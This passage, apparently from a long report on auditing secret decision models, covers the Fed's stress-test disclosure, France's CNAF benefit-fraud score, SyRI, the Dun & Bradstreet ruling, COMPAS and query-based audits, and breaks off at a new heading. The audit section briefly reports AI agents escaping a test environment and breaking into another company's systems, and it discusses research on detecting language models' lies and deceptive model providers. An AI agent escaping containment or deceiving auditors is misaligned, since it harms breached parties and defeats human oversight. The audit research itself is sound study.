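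The October proposal would require the Fed to publish full model documentation and the planned scenarios every year, and to invite comments on the scenarios and on any material change to the models before using it. The final rules are largely the same, according to TNOnline's *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, a Brazilian news report on the Fed's announcement. They also set the models for the 2027 test and, from 2028, base each bank's buffer on the average of its last two results. On 3 December 2026, the banking groups told a federal court in Ohio that they were dropping their lawsuit (Hill, 2026, *Bank Groups Drop Fed Stress-Testing Suit After Overhaul*).

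### Bowman's case and Barr's

Michelle Bowman, who now runs the Fed's bank supervision, argued for disclosure in her *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). She said that banks could not plan properly around a requirement they didn't understand and had no meaningful way to appeal against it, and that public criticism should make the models more accurate. She regretted that the Fed had acted only once a lawsuit was inevitable.

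Another governor, Stephen Miran, put the point about accuracy more strongly. American Banker's *Fed proposal would publish full stress test models* quotes him as saying that the test had "not yet faced the rigorous testing" that disclosure would bring. The Fed's staff could test a secret model, but outsiders couldn't know how well they had done it or try tests the staff hadn't thought of.

Barr replied that public comment would make the test weaker. Banks write many of the comments, and they have reason to point out where a model overstates their losses but not where it understates them. If the Fed corrects only the errors it hears about, requirements will gradually fall even if every correction is right. This resembles the problem of selective labels. Like the fraud agency in the earlier example, the Fed would hear about its false alarms but not about the dangers it had missed.

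Academics and campaigners can comment too, and they may report errors in the other direction. But they seldom have loan records as good as a bank's.

Barr thought the slide had already begun. The proposal also changed the models, and he calculated that the new ones for loan, trading and operational losses would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point in the 2024 or 2025 test, or about $115 billion across the banks. The Fed expected a new model of bank income to offset most of this. Barr doubted that the offset would last, because that model relies on the banks' own estimates, and a bank that knows this has a reason to make its estimates more optimistic.

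The Fed says the final rules should not materially change the total capital that banks must hold. It also expects the year-to-year swings in requirements to shrink by about half. The second figure isn't much evidence that disclosure improves the models, because averaging could produce it alone. If x is a bank's result each year, its averaged requirement changes from one year to the next by

(xₜ + xₜ₋₁)/2 − (xₜ₋₁ + xₜ₋₂)/2 = (xₜ − xₜ₋₂)/2

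When a bank's results vary at random around a steady level, averaging them over two years typically halves the year-to-year change in its requirement. Averaging also delays the response to real danger. If a bank's result jumps from 3% to 5% because it has taken on riskier loans, its requirement will be 4% in the first year and 5% only in the second.

Neither statement shows how well the secret models worked. Bowman gives no figures for their errors, and Barr gives none to show that frequent updating kept them accurate. Barr fairly objects that the proposal accepted that gaming would increase but did not estimate by how much. The Fed can't make the models secret again if the increase is large.

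Barr has also suggested a way to avoid the choice. He would separate capital requirements from the test results, according to Bloomberg Law's *Fed's Barr Offers Alternative Reforms to Big-Bank Stress Test* (2025). Banks would gain less by gaming the test and would have less reason to demand its equations, though they would presumably want to know how the Fed set their capital requirements instead.

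### Will yearly comment freeze the models again?

Barr predicted in October 2025 that the comment process would cause the models to "ossify", and early the next year he said this had begun. The Federal Reserve (2026) decided to use mostly the 2025 models for the 2026 test while it read the comments. It also kept every bank's buffer at its existing level until 2027. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension and Final 2026 Stress Test* (2026), Barr called those levels outdated and argued that the Fed should use the latest information about each bank's risks. Bowman answered in the Fed's announcement that waiting would let the Fed correct faults in the models first.

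A pause of a year or so during a complete overhaul is much less serious than OFHEO's six years, and it was easy to see. The Federal Reserve (2026) still ran the test in June, which all 32 banks passed, and published the results. These gave anyone at least some basis for judging how far a bank's frozen buffer had fallen behind its risks.

The Fed's new system differs from OFHEO's in ways that should help. The Fed has to publish its models every year, so it regularly has a reason to check whether they are still right. It doesn't depend on Congress for a yearly budget. The comment requirement covers only material changes, whereas OFHEO had put every weight into a regulation. However, the October proposal asked whether the Fed should write its models into regulations too, which would have made its system much closer to OFHEO's.

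Requiring comment only on "material" changes would still probably delay the most urgent ones. Small updates can go ahead quickly, but a model that has drifted badly needs a large one. Refitting OFHEO's formula would have raised expected losses at the time of the rescue from 0.51% to 1.7%, and it's hard to imagine a definition of "material" that would exclude that change.

The delay could also be long enough to matter. The first round took 11 months from proposal to final rules, and the new models will not affect any bank's capital until 2027. Later rounds should be shorter, because the Fed will be changing parts of the models rather than introducing them all at once. But refitting would have given OFHEO a lead of only three quarters, and waiting a year for comments on each refit could have used up much of it.

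The calendar adds some delay. To allow time for comments on the scenarios, the Fed's staff proposed in a memo that the test start from banks' balance sheets on 30 September instead of 31 December (Federal Reserve, 2025). With results due in June, the balance-sheet data would be about nine months old at publication, up from six.

The Fed could reduce the risk of freezing its models by asking for comments on how it refits a model, and then refitting it every year without asking again. Commenters would still see the new weights and could object to the method if the results looked wrong. This would handle changes in how strongly a known factor affects losses, but the Fed would still have to go through the full process if a new kind of loan needed a new variable.

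Yearly publication also won't reveal decay unless someone compares the models' predictions with what happened. Because the imaginary recession in a stress test almost never arrives, Frame and colleagues fed in real house prices and interest rates, then compared predicted defaults with actual ones. The Fed could do the same each year for every main type of loan, but the summary of its proposal doesn't list this comparison among the things it would publish. The comparison wouldn't reveal any of the equations, so the Fed could have published it even while the models were secret. It would also show where the models understate losses, which banks have no reason to point out.

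## When do courts make the owner of a secret model explain it?

The threat of a lawsuit from the banks helped lead the Federal Reserve to disclose its stress-test models. Benefit claimants, defendants and people refused credit have also gone to court over secret models, with less money and mixed results. To keep a model secret, governments usually argue that disclosure would help people cheat, while companies usually claim that the model is a trade secret.

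### The French family-benefits score

France's national family benefits fund (CNAF) pays 13.8 million households a month. Its model scores each of them monthly for the risk of an overpayment totalling at least €600 over at least six months. Staff receive a list of files ranked from highest to lowest score and decide which to check. They made 166,000 such checks in 2024, a third of them in person, according to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026).

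La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, asked CNAF for the model's source code. In France anyone can request a government program's code without giving a reason. CNAF refused, saying publication would harm its fight against fraud. Bastien Le Querrec, a legal specialist at the group, told Viva Magazine that the commission that reviews such refusals found in December 2022 that CNAF could withhold the current version but had to release old ones. He said CNAF handed over two the following year, one from 2010 or 2011 and one from 2014, and blacked out some criteria it still used.

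La Quadrature du Net inferred that one blacked-out variable was probably living in a disadvantaged neighbourhood, because CNAF had mentioned it in its reply to the commission. The group also used the code to simulate scores for different households, and found that the score rose as a household met more of the criteria linked to poverty.

CNAF's anti-fraud argument fits this model only partly. The agency stresses that it uses its own model to find mistakes, intentional or not, and only 7% of the checks the model prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. Most of the people it flagged probably had no scheme to adjust. But those checks accounted for 26% of all the fraud that the benefit offices detected, so CNAF did have some ability to detect fraud to protect.

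Releasing only retired versions gives fraudsters little help, since the rules in them no longer apply, but it also means outsiders can't warn that a rule is out of date while it still affects people. CNAF built its next version in 2018, using data from October 2015 to March 2017. Staff used that version from late 2019 until January 2026, when its newest training data was almost nine years old.

By then the government had reformed in-work benefit in 2019 and housing benefit in 2021. Under a third reform, which reached most of the country in March 2025, the state fills in claimants' income declarations for two benefits, using data from employers and social insurance bodies. This should prevent many of the mistakes that lead to overpayments, which the model was meant to detect. The reform therefore caused concept drift, because a household with the same facts on file is now less likely to have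 been overpaid. Checks normally look back two years, so by December 2025 ten of the 24 months under review came after the reform in most areas.

CNAF could have measured the effect without outsiders. Its staff check 6,000 randomly chosen files every year, whatever the model's scores, and France's national audit court examines whether the sample is representative. CNAF could have compared the old model's scores with those results each year to see whether its precision and recall were falling. When it explained the replacement, it cited the reforms that the old model didn't account for, not a measured loss of accuracy.

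### What did the new code show?

CNAF published the new model's code on 15 January 2026. The model is a logistic regression, like Epic's first sepsis model. It uses one formula with 17 variables for the months before the state began filling in declarations, and another with 11 variables for the months after. The final score is an average of the two, weighted by how many of the last 24 months fall under each.

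The agency also published each variable's odds ratio, the number by which it multiplies the odds of a large overpayment if everything else stays the same. These are some of them:

| Fact about the household | Odds ratio, before reform | Odds ratio, after reform | Share of such files with a large overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income at least twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 | 4% |
| Child over 19 at home | 1.5 | 2.1 | 32% |
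| Minimum income benefit above €560 a month | 1.8 | Not used | 37% |
| All benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 | 33% |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 | 42% |

A household with a 10% risk has odds of 1 to 9. If it also received more than €250 a month in in-work benefit, the first formula would raise the odds to 2.7 to 9, a risk of about 23%.

La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a court filing on behalf of 15 organisations, goes through these numbers one by one. French law forbids discrimination on grounds that include family situation and economic vulnerability. The organisations argue that an odds ratio above 1 on such a ground shows direct discrimination, because the characteristic makes a check more likely. They accept that CNAF needs the same facts to calculate benefits, but say this doesn't entitle it to use them to choose whom to investigate.

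CNAF replies that most of its benefits depend on income, so any useful model will reflect people's economic situation. In-work benefit requires a declaration every quarter covering many kinds of income, and each one is another chance to make a mistake. The agency left nationality, sex and address out of the model. It also points out that the model picks fewer households with no income than a random draw would, because they have less to get wrong.

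The last column of the table supports CNAF's factual case. In its whole sample, 18% of files had a large overpayment, compared with 42% of files with the highest in-work benefit. It is for the courts to decide whether a public body may use such a pattern to choose whom to check, but both sides can now refer to the model's actual weights when they argue about it.

Campaigners also object that CNAF withheld the training data. According to Clubic, they argue that nobody can tell from the code alone whether the model reproduces or worsens social bias. The objection is fair, but CNAF has partly answered it by publishing statistics on the training data, which came from 12,000 files randomly checked over two years. For each fact, the agency gives its frequency in that sample and how often it went with a large overpayment. Readers can therefore check that an odds ratio points in a plausible direction,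 but they would need the individual records to refit the formula or test whether it works equally well for different groups. CNAF could hardly publish those records without risking claimants' privacy.

The code does not show one of the model's most contested effects, the high scores it gives many single parents. No variable identifies single parents, and 98% of them fall into a broad category with an odds ratio of 1. They make up 43% of the households in the top 5% of scores under the first formula and 40% under the second. These figures come from CNAF's minutes of an ethics working group meeting, *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025). Under the 2018 model, single parents made up 49% of the top 1%.

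Single parents account for only 27% of large overpayments, which makes 49% look excessive. But 31% of their files contain a large overpayment, compared with an average of 18%, so a model that ranked risk perfectly would also put many single parents near the top. To show that CNAF's model treats them unfairly, someone would need to compare how often flags are right for single parents and for everyone else. CNAF calculated the shares by scoring its claimants, which an outsider with the code but no claimants' records can't do.

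### The case before the Conseil d'État

In October 2024, fifteen organisations took CNAF to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Ten more have since joined them. They want the court to stop the scoring. They allege discrimination and also rely on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing.

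CNAF says that the score decides nothing, because a member of staff chooses which files to check. Each side can find support in the ethics group's minutes. Under the 2018 model, staff had left 37% of the files with a score of 0.9 or more unchecked after a year. They checked nearly all of the files in the top 1%, however. (Both figures can be right if considerably more than 1% of files scored at least 0.9.)

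Secrecy has made the case harder to prove. The organisations are challenging a decision CNAF took while the 2018 model was in use, but they still didn't have that model's weights when they filed their observations on 30 January 2026. According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of its current code in a brief dated 20 January, five days after it had put that code on its website. The challengers have had to argue from older versions and from an internal study by CNAF's own statisticians of who receives the highest scores. CNAF has questioned the study's reliability in court.

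According to Génération-NT's *L'algorithme de la CAF est désormais dans le viseur de 25 organisations*, France's independent rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, thought the evidence was strong enough to establish a presumption of indirect discrimination. CNAF would then have to prove that the model does not discriminate, or that there is a good enough reason for treating groups differently. Such a presumption can make up for some of the secrecy, because the side that holds the evidence may lose if it doesn't produce that evidence.

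As of early 2026, the Conseil d'État had not ruled. The written phase was due to close at the end of January, and the organisations expected a public hearing in the spring. According to a press release from ENAR, an anti-racism network that supports them, they also want the French judges to refer the case to the EU Court of Justice so that the answer would apply across Europe.

### The Dutch court that could not check a model

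A Dutch court had already dealt with a government that wouldn't show its model to anyone. System Risk Indication, or SyRI, let public bodies combine their records on work, tax, housing, benefits, debts and other matters to find people who might be committing fraud. The state withheld the risk model and its indicators, arguing that people who knew them could adjust their behaviour.

The Hague District Court struck down the legislation behind SyRI on 5 February 2020. The judges accepted that the state had a legitimate interest in fighting fraud and could use new technology to do it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows a state to intrude on private life only as far as necessary, and the judges could not tell whether SyRI met that test. The state said that SyRI only compared data and did not use a self-learning system. The judges could not confirm this without the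 model, the indicators or any other objective information.

The lack of verifiable information also affected the court's reasoning about discrimination. The authorities had used SyRI only in neighbourhoods they regarded as problem areas, which created a risk of bias against poorer people and migrants. The court couldn't assess whether the model's design guarded against that risk, and it counted this against the state. The government did not appeal.

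The court never found that SyRI was inaccurate. It lacked the evidence to do so, and it didn't need to, because the question was whether the law contained enough safeguards. The judgment helps anyone worried about decay, because it shows that a state can lose when nobody is able to check its model, even if nobody has shown that the model failed. But that help is limited, because the judgment did not require the state to measure how well such models work.

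SyRI also left most people unaware that a model had assessed them, because the law did not require the authorities to tell each person. Someone who does not know that a model contributed to a decision cannot ask for an explanation. A French law of 2016 requires public bodies to tell people when an algorithm has contributed to an individual decision about them. In *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, Forteza, a member of the French parliament, asked the government how CNAF was applying the law.

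### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman, known in court as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough. When CK asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached that result, it replied that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her. But the score it sent her indicated very good credit, which contradicted the decision.

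An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, then decided that the company had done its duty, although it had told CK nothing more. She went to court again, and the court appointed an expert. The expert thought that the company should give CK the data it had used, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. The expert also thought that the company should list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check its answers.

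The Vienna court asked the EU Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court confirmed that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of how the system works and of the result it gave. The company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, clearly enough for her to understand which data it used and how. It cannot excuse itself by saying that the model is complicated.

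Handing over the algorithm would not satisfy that duty. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. The right exists so that people can give their side and contest the decision, and most people could not do that with a page of coefficients. For the same reason, the company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm.

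The judges suggested that it might be enough simply to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. If a lender approves scores of 600 or more and an applicant has 570, it could tell her that she would have scored 610 if she had been at her address for three years instead of one. She could then point out that she has lived there for four, or argue that her address has nothing to do with whether she pays her bills. Such an answer reveals a small part of the decision boundary, so gaming is still a concern, but it reveals much less than the formula would.

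The explanation might also be false. In CK's case, the score she received didn't match the one that lost her the contract. The court said that if there really were two results, the company had to explain why they differed. But it did not endorse giving the expert's list to CK herself, because the list would contain other people's data.

### Who gets to see the trade secret?

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country cannot settle the matter in advance like this. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. It may let the person see all of the material, part of it or perhaps very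 little, but it can't refuse to tell them anything at all.

This is a form of closed review, and it lets a judge test whether the material is a trade secret in the first place. Under EU law, information qualifies only if people in the field don't generally know it, its secrecy gives it commercial value, and its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The judge can also compare the explanation with the formula and with other people's scores. In CK's case, that should show whether the company really gave her data equal weight.

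The second purpose depends on the reviewer's skill. The Vienna court decided that only an expert could say what the company needed to disclose, and a busy authority may not hire one for a dispute over €10 a month. The person also has to trust a check she can't see. The court asked what rights CK should have if only a judge saw the secret material, but the ruling doesn't specify any. CK could end up in a similar position to Jake Hurfurt, who had to argue with the DWP about documents that the tribunal had read but he hadn't.

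The right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, so an operator can try to avoid it by putting a person between the score and the outcome. The EU judges partly closed this gap in 2023, when they held in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. CK benefited from this approach because the phone operator had acted on a score that another company had calculated. Whether the approach also covers CNAF probably depends on how the French judges interpret the two figures about which files staff check.

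### What have American courts required?

In the United States, people seeking an explanation of a secret model have mostly had to rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment before the state takes away someone's liberty or property. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a due process claim failed to get a model disclosed. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after receiving a report that included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company behind COMPAS would not disclose how the tool weighted its inputs because it considered this a trade secret.

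Loomis argued that he could not check the accuracy of information used to sentence him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the answers and records that went into the score, and that the judge would have given the same sentence without it. The court let judges keep using the tool as long as the score did not determine the sentence. But checking the inputs would not have revealed a badly chosen weight. A formula that gives too much importance to age can produce a bad score even when the person's date of birth is correct.

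The court did require written warnings to accompany the scores, stating that the company keeps its method secret, that nobody had completed a study to validate the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change. The court therefore understood the risk of drift, but it did not require anyone to tell sentencing judges whether drift had occurred.

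Houston's teachers did better in court a year later. Their school district rated them partly by a "value-added" score, which compares pupils' test results with a statistical model's predictions, and it wanted to dismiss teachers whose scores stayed low. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its code secret. The district conceded that teachers could not independently verify their scores. The district was also slow to correct mistakes, because changing one teacher's data meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could alter everyone else's score.

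In May 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' due process claim go to trial, finding that they had no meaningful way to check their scores. The judge thought the remedy for an unfair secret algorithm was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact", which meant that SAS could keep its code but the district might not be able to use it to fire teachers. The case settled that October, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

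Much of the difference between the two cases comes from how heavily each decision relied on the score. The Wisconsin judges believed that COMPAS had made no difference to the sentence, while the Houston district meant to act on its ratings. But the Houston judge rejected a separate argument that the scores were too poor a measure for a rational government to use, because the constitution allows public bodies to rely on fairly imprecise measures. The teachers therefore had much less chance of winning by showing that correctly calculated scores predicted poorly than by arguing that they couldn't check the calculations.

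A 2026 ruling on an Army contract applied a lower standard than either case. While the Army was choosing a company to provide support services at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, one of its analysts tried out an AI tool on three of the bids. TRAX International, a losing bidder, wanted the tool's reports added to the record that the court would review. The government answered that the reports were an experiment and had played no part in the decision.

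The US Court of Federal Claims ordered the reports into the record anyway, according to the National Law Review. The government had first said that the evaluation board saw only one of the three and found it unusable. It later emerged that the other two had gone to the contracting officer and two board members. The court held that officials had considered the reports by looking at them, whether or not they relied on them. Under this test, a challenger doesn't have to disprove an operator's claim that a score made no difference, which is an easy claim to make.

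Once the reports were in the record, the court found passages in the Army's evaluation of the third bidder that matched the AI's text almost sentence for sentence. It didn't need the tool's code to find them. TRAX still lost on this point because the Army's evaluation of TRAX had little in common with the AI report, and TRAX could not trace any mistake to the tool. The ruling covers only reports that officials considered during the evaluation and that bear on the bidder's claims. It doesn't require agencies to keep or produce everything an AI tool writes.

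### Can an explanation reveal decay?

CK would learn from a complete and truthful explanation which facts lowered her score and what would have raised it. Both follow from the company's formula and her own data, so two identical applicants five years apart would get identical explanations. An explanation therefore can't reveal decay any more than the unchanged code in the fraud example could.

In CNAF's formula for the months before the state filled in declarations, receiving more than €560 a month in minimum income benefit multiplies the odds of a large overpayment by 1.8. The formula for later months doesn't use the amount of that benefit. If CNAF had kept only the first formula, a claimant flagged partly because of this benefit would have received the same accurate explanation in 2024 and in 2027, with no indication that the benefit was no longer a good reason to flag her.

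Collecting many explanations would help only a little, because people seldom demand a reason for a loan they received or an investigation they avoided. Benefit claimants usually find out whether a check found an overpayment, so a claimants' group could pool a thousand such results to estimate the model's precision, though not its recall. But people with a grievance would be more likely to take part, so the estimate would probably be too low.

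The Vienna expert's list comes closest to a real test. A year of scores produced by the same rule would show whether the company treated CK as it treated others, but not whether any of the scores were right. If the list also recorded who later failed to pay, a judge could compare predictions with results, at least for people who had managed to get credit somewhere. A second such list from a later year would show whether the predictions had become less accurate. A court would have to ask for the payment records specifically, because the explanation CK is entitled to doesn't have to include them.

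CNAF plans to collect much of this evidence for its new model, which it intends to leave unchanged for several years. It will track how many of the files staff check contain an overpayment and how large the sums are, then compare these results with those from a random draw and from picking the households that receive the most money. The comparison with a random draw suits this model better than recall, the share of all households with large overpayments that staff find. Large overpayments affected 18% of the sampled files, which would be about 2.5 million households, so even if all 166,000 checks found one, staff would catch fewer than 7% of these households.

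The yearly random sample of 6,000 files is big enough to detect a serious decline in the model's performance. The top 5% of scores covers 300 files. If the share of those with a large overpayment fell from 50% to 40%, the drop could probably be distinguished from chance, though a fall of two or three points could not. CNAF has promised to share its monitoring figures with its ethics committee. A claimant who requested them under the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling would probably fail, because the figures measure how the model performs on everyone, not how it used her data.

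## How much can an auditor learn from queries alone?

An auditor with query-only access can only submit cases to a system and see its outputs. An auditor with this access to DWP's benefit advances model could invent a request, change the applicant's age from 40 to 60 and see whether the score rose. Thousands of invented requests would show how much each fact affects the score and roughly where the threshold lies. But an invented request is neither fraudulent nor honest, so the auditor still wouldn't know whether the model flags the right people.

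### What each kind of access shows

| What the auditor gets | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | How the rule treats any case the auditor submits | Whether those decisions are right |
| Queries and outcome labels | Average error, error by group and, with labels from different years, change over time | Very rare failures, and the causes of errors |
| Internal representations (the numbers a neural network computes between input and output) | Some signs that an output is misleading | How often the decisions are right |
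| Parameters | The exact rule, and whether two versions are identical | Whether the rule still fits the world |
| Training data and code | Where the rule's patterns came from, and how old they are | How the finished model behaves |
| Development records | What the builder tested, knew and decided | How the model behaves now |

Outcome labels are the most useful addition for an auditor checking whether a rule works, and they sometimes make queries unnecessary. In 2021 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights examined the Dutch childcare benefit algorithm using only counts of its correct and incorrect decisions about men and women. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) reports that the analysis served as evidence of indirect discrimination in legal proceedings against the government.

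Such comparisons need many cases. Zaccour and colleagues simulated audits of a model that predicts reoffending among people on parole in the US state of Georgia. When the model's true flag rates for Black and White people differed by seven percentage points, more than 10% of audits with 1,000 cases showed the wrong group being flagged more often. With 500 cases, a quarter did. Sampling error alone would cause this mistake in only about one in 100 audits with 1,000 cases. The simulation also retrained the model and resampled the cases, which probably explains much of the rest. Comparing recall takes even more cases, because only actual positives count. A random sample of 1,000 claims with 2% fraud contains about 20 fraudulent ones, far too few to split by age or nationality.

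An auditor can test the system people will face by querying it, but can't tell from the training data and code how a particular model behaves, because the same data and code can produce many different models. For that reason, Cen and Alur (2024) argue in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that query access is the minimum for a meaningful audit, though not always enough.

Queries are much weaker at finding causes. Around 2017, one of the formulas behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's own data scientists later found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider running queries might have noticed that such posts ranked high, but the reason was in the formula.

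Auditors working inside a company may still be unable to query its models. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers carried out the only external investigation, spending six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

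### Casper's objection and the arithmetic of rare failures

In 2021 Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than reading its source code, and gave input/output testing as an example. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) call that claim unsubstantiated and argue the opposite in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They say queries don't reveal which component of a system caused a failure or how to repair it, and the results depend heavily on which cases the auditor thinks to try. They also point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions.

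Some simple arithmetic shows how much an auditor can establish, and under which assumptions. Suppose a system fails on a share p of the cases it meets. The chance that n independent random tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If a system fails at rate p, the chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so this chance falls to 5% when p ≈ 3/n. An auditor who runs 300 tests without a failure can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if one test fails.

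The tests must be a random draw from the cases the system handles in practice. Thirty thousand invented cases, or cases from a different hospital, don't support the same conclusion. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across everyone. If a group makes up 4% of claimants, 30,000 random tests include about 1,200 of its members, and finding no failures shows only that the system fails fewer than about 1 in 400 of them.

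Someone also has to recognise each failure. The output alone is enough if a program crashes or returns an impossible score. To identify a wrong fraud flag, staff would have to investigate the claim, and 30,000 investigations is five times the random sample that the French benefits agency checks each year. Fraud rules are wrong far more often than once in 10,000 cases, so a few thousand investigated claims are usually enough to audit them. Larger samples matter for systems that rarely fail but do great harm when they do.

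Even a very low failure rate gives little protection against an adversary. A fraudster who finds the one kind of claim in 10,000 that the rule misses can submit it again and again. Casper and colleagues have a strong case for inside access when adversaries are a concern. An auditor with a neural network's parameters can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output towards a failure, and search in that direction instead of relying on chance.

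### Why a new version needs new tests

All those tests measure the failure rate of the version the auditor queried, not of any later version. An auditor who knew that the vendor had changed only the colour of a button could reasonably keep the old result, but query-only access doesn't reveal what changed, or even whether anything did. For example, Facebook's algorithm changed without notice while researchers were studying whether it polarised users in 2020 (cited in Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026, *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*).

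Repeating old queries helps a little to show whether a system has changed. If the system always gives the same output for the same input, one different answer proves that it has changed. Identical answers are much weaker evidence that it hasn't, because if the new version differs on one case in 10,000, an auditor who repeats 1,000 random queries has about a 90% chance of seeing no difference. Someone with the parameters of both versions could compare them directly.

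Cen and Alur stress that query tests have the practical advantage of not depending on how the system works inside. An auditor can run the same tests on every new version, even if the vendor replaces a short formula with a neural network.

If the world changes but the rule doesn't, as in the earlier fraud example, repeated queries get the same answers, so the auditor needs new outcome labels.

### A blinded test on 32 stroke models

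Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, measured how many planted flaws can be found through queries. Using records from a large stroke trial of the 1990s, they trained eight models to predict how patients would fare after six months. They made three flawed copies of each model. One predicted too low a risk for some group of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary point, such as a particular age. The flaws were large. The first kind, for example, would lower a patient's prediction from 50% to 27%.

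GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. It could write code and obtain predictions but had no access to the models' internals or to any patient's outcome. Its instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for but didn't mention planted flaws. A typical audit took 16 minutes.

Astra found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs on the flawed models. All three misses were on one model, which had the smallest of the reversed effects. The researchers, who knew which kinds of flaw to expect, wrote a short program that found all 24 flaws.

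False alarms were the weak point. Of the 1,089 reported problems that the researchers could check, 60% failed a test fixed in advance, when about 10% had been expected to fail. Most of the failed reports described something real but small, but 15% of all the checkable reports described something the researchers couldn't find in the model. When a run found a planted flaw, the flaw was nearly always first on the list. But ranking first doesn't show that a problem is real, because 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also produced a list, often with a spurious problem at the top. An auditor would have to check each report with further queries, which can at least be done without outcome data.

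Queries could not show which of a model's patterns hold among patients. Astra listed 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and only 11% of them held among patients who joined the trial later, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of factors.

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Computation, not weight access*, the same two researchers (Liu and Yang, 2026) compared audits with and without the parameters. They simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a small neural network on records that undercounted deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra identified this group in all three runs with the parameters and all three without them. It needed the parameters only to repair the network, which was the task it did worst. Its best repairs removed most of the error for these women but also shifted the predictions for everyone else.

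Even the successful audits did not show that the odd pattern they found was an error. A network that had correctly learned that older women farmers survive more often would give the same outputs as one trained on bad records. To tell the two networks apart, someone would have to find out how many of these women actually died.

Both experiments qualify Casper and colleagues' argument, at least for small models with few inputs. The stroke models had 25 inputs, and the 21 yes-or-no inputs alone have about two million combinations. A program can test a large share of those combinations, but only a tiny fraction of the texts someone might type into a chatbot. Every planted flaw affected at least 1% of patients, so the success rate is weak evidence of whether an auditor would find a flaw that affects one in 10,000.

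Astra also wrote a long formula to imitate each stroke model, and on average these formulas reproduced 97.6% of the variation in the predictions (on the log-odds scale). With models this small, unlimited queries seem to reveal most of the rule. Cen and Alur suggest that query access can ease fears about trade secrets, but a vendor of such a model would still need to limit the number of queries or bind the auditor to confidentiality.

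### What can data buy when access is refused?

Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks to act as auditors, then varied each auditor's size, the number of queries it could make and how much of the audited model it could see. They were trying to measure how much more of one would make up for less of another.

In one task, auditors estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups, across 1,650 small models trained on artificial data. Going from 4 queries to 100 cut the typical error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest auditors. Seeing the model's internals cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

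Access mattered much more when the auditor had to judge whether a reported answer was the model's real answer to the query. Auditors that saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance (an AUROC of about 0.5), however many queries they made. Access to both the model's raw score and its internal layers raised the AUROC to about 0.7 on average, which is still not very reliable.

In the last task, the auditors had to detect lies by four large language models. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to the internals, they reached an AUROC of 0.90. Adding access to one internal layer raised this to 0.98, and with that layer they reached 0.92 from only 100 transcripts. But for auditors with the most data and full access, AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they hadn't seen in training. These results support Casper and colleagues' view that internals contain useful evidence, though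 an auditor can't count on that evidence to detect a new kind of lie.

A regulator that can't get a model's parameters might therefore accept more data instead if it wants to compare groups, but not if it doubts the operator's honesty. The exact amounts of data that made up for missing parameters won't carry over to a real audit. In the first two tasks, the auditing networks learned from more than 1,000 other models for which the researchers knew the right answers, and nobody has a collection like that for a secret fraud model.

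### When the operator answers differently

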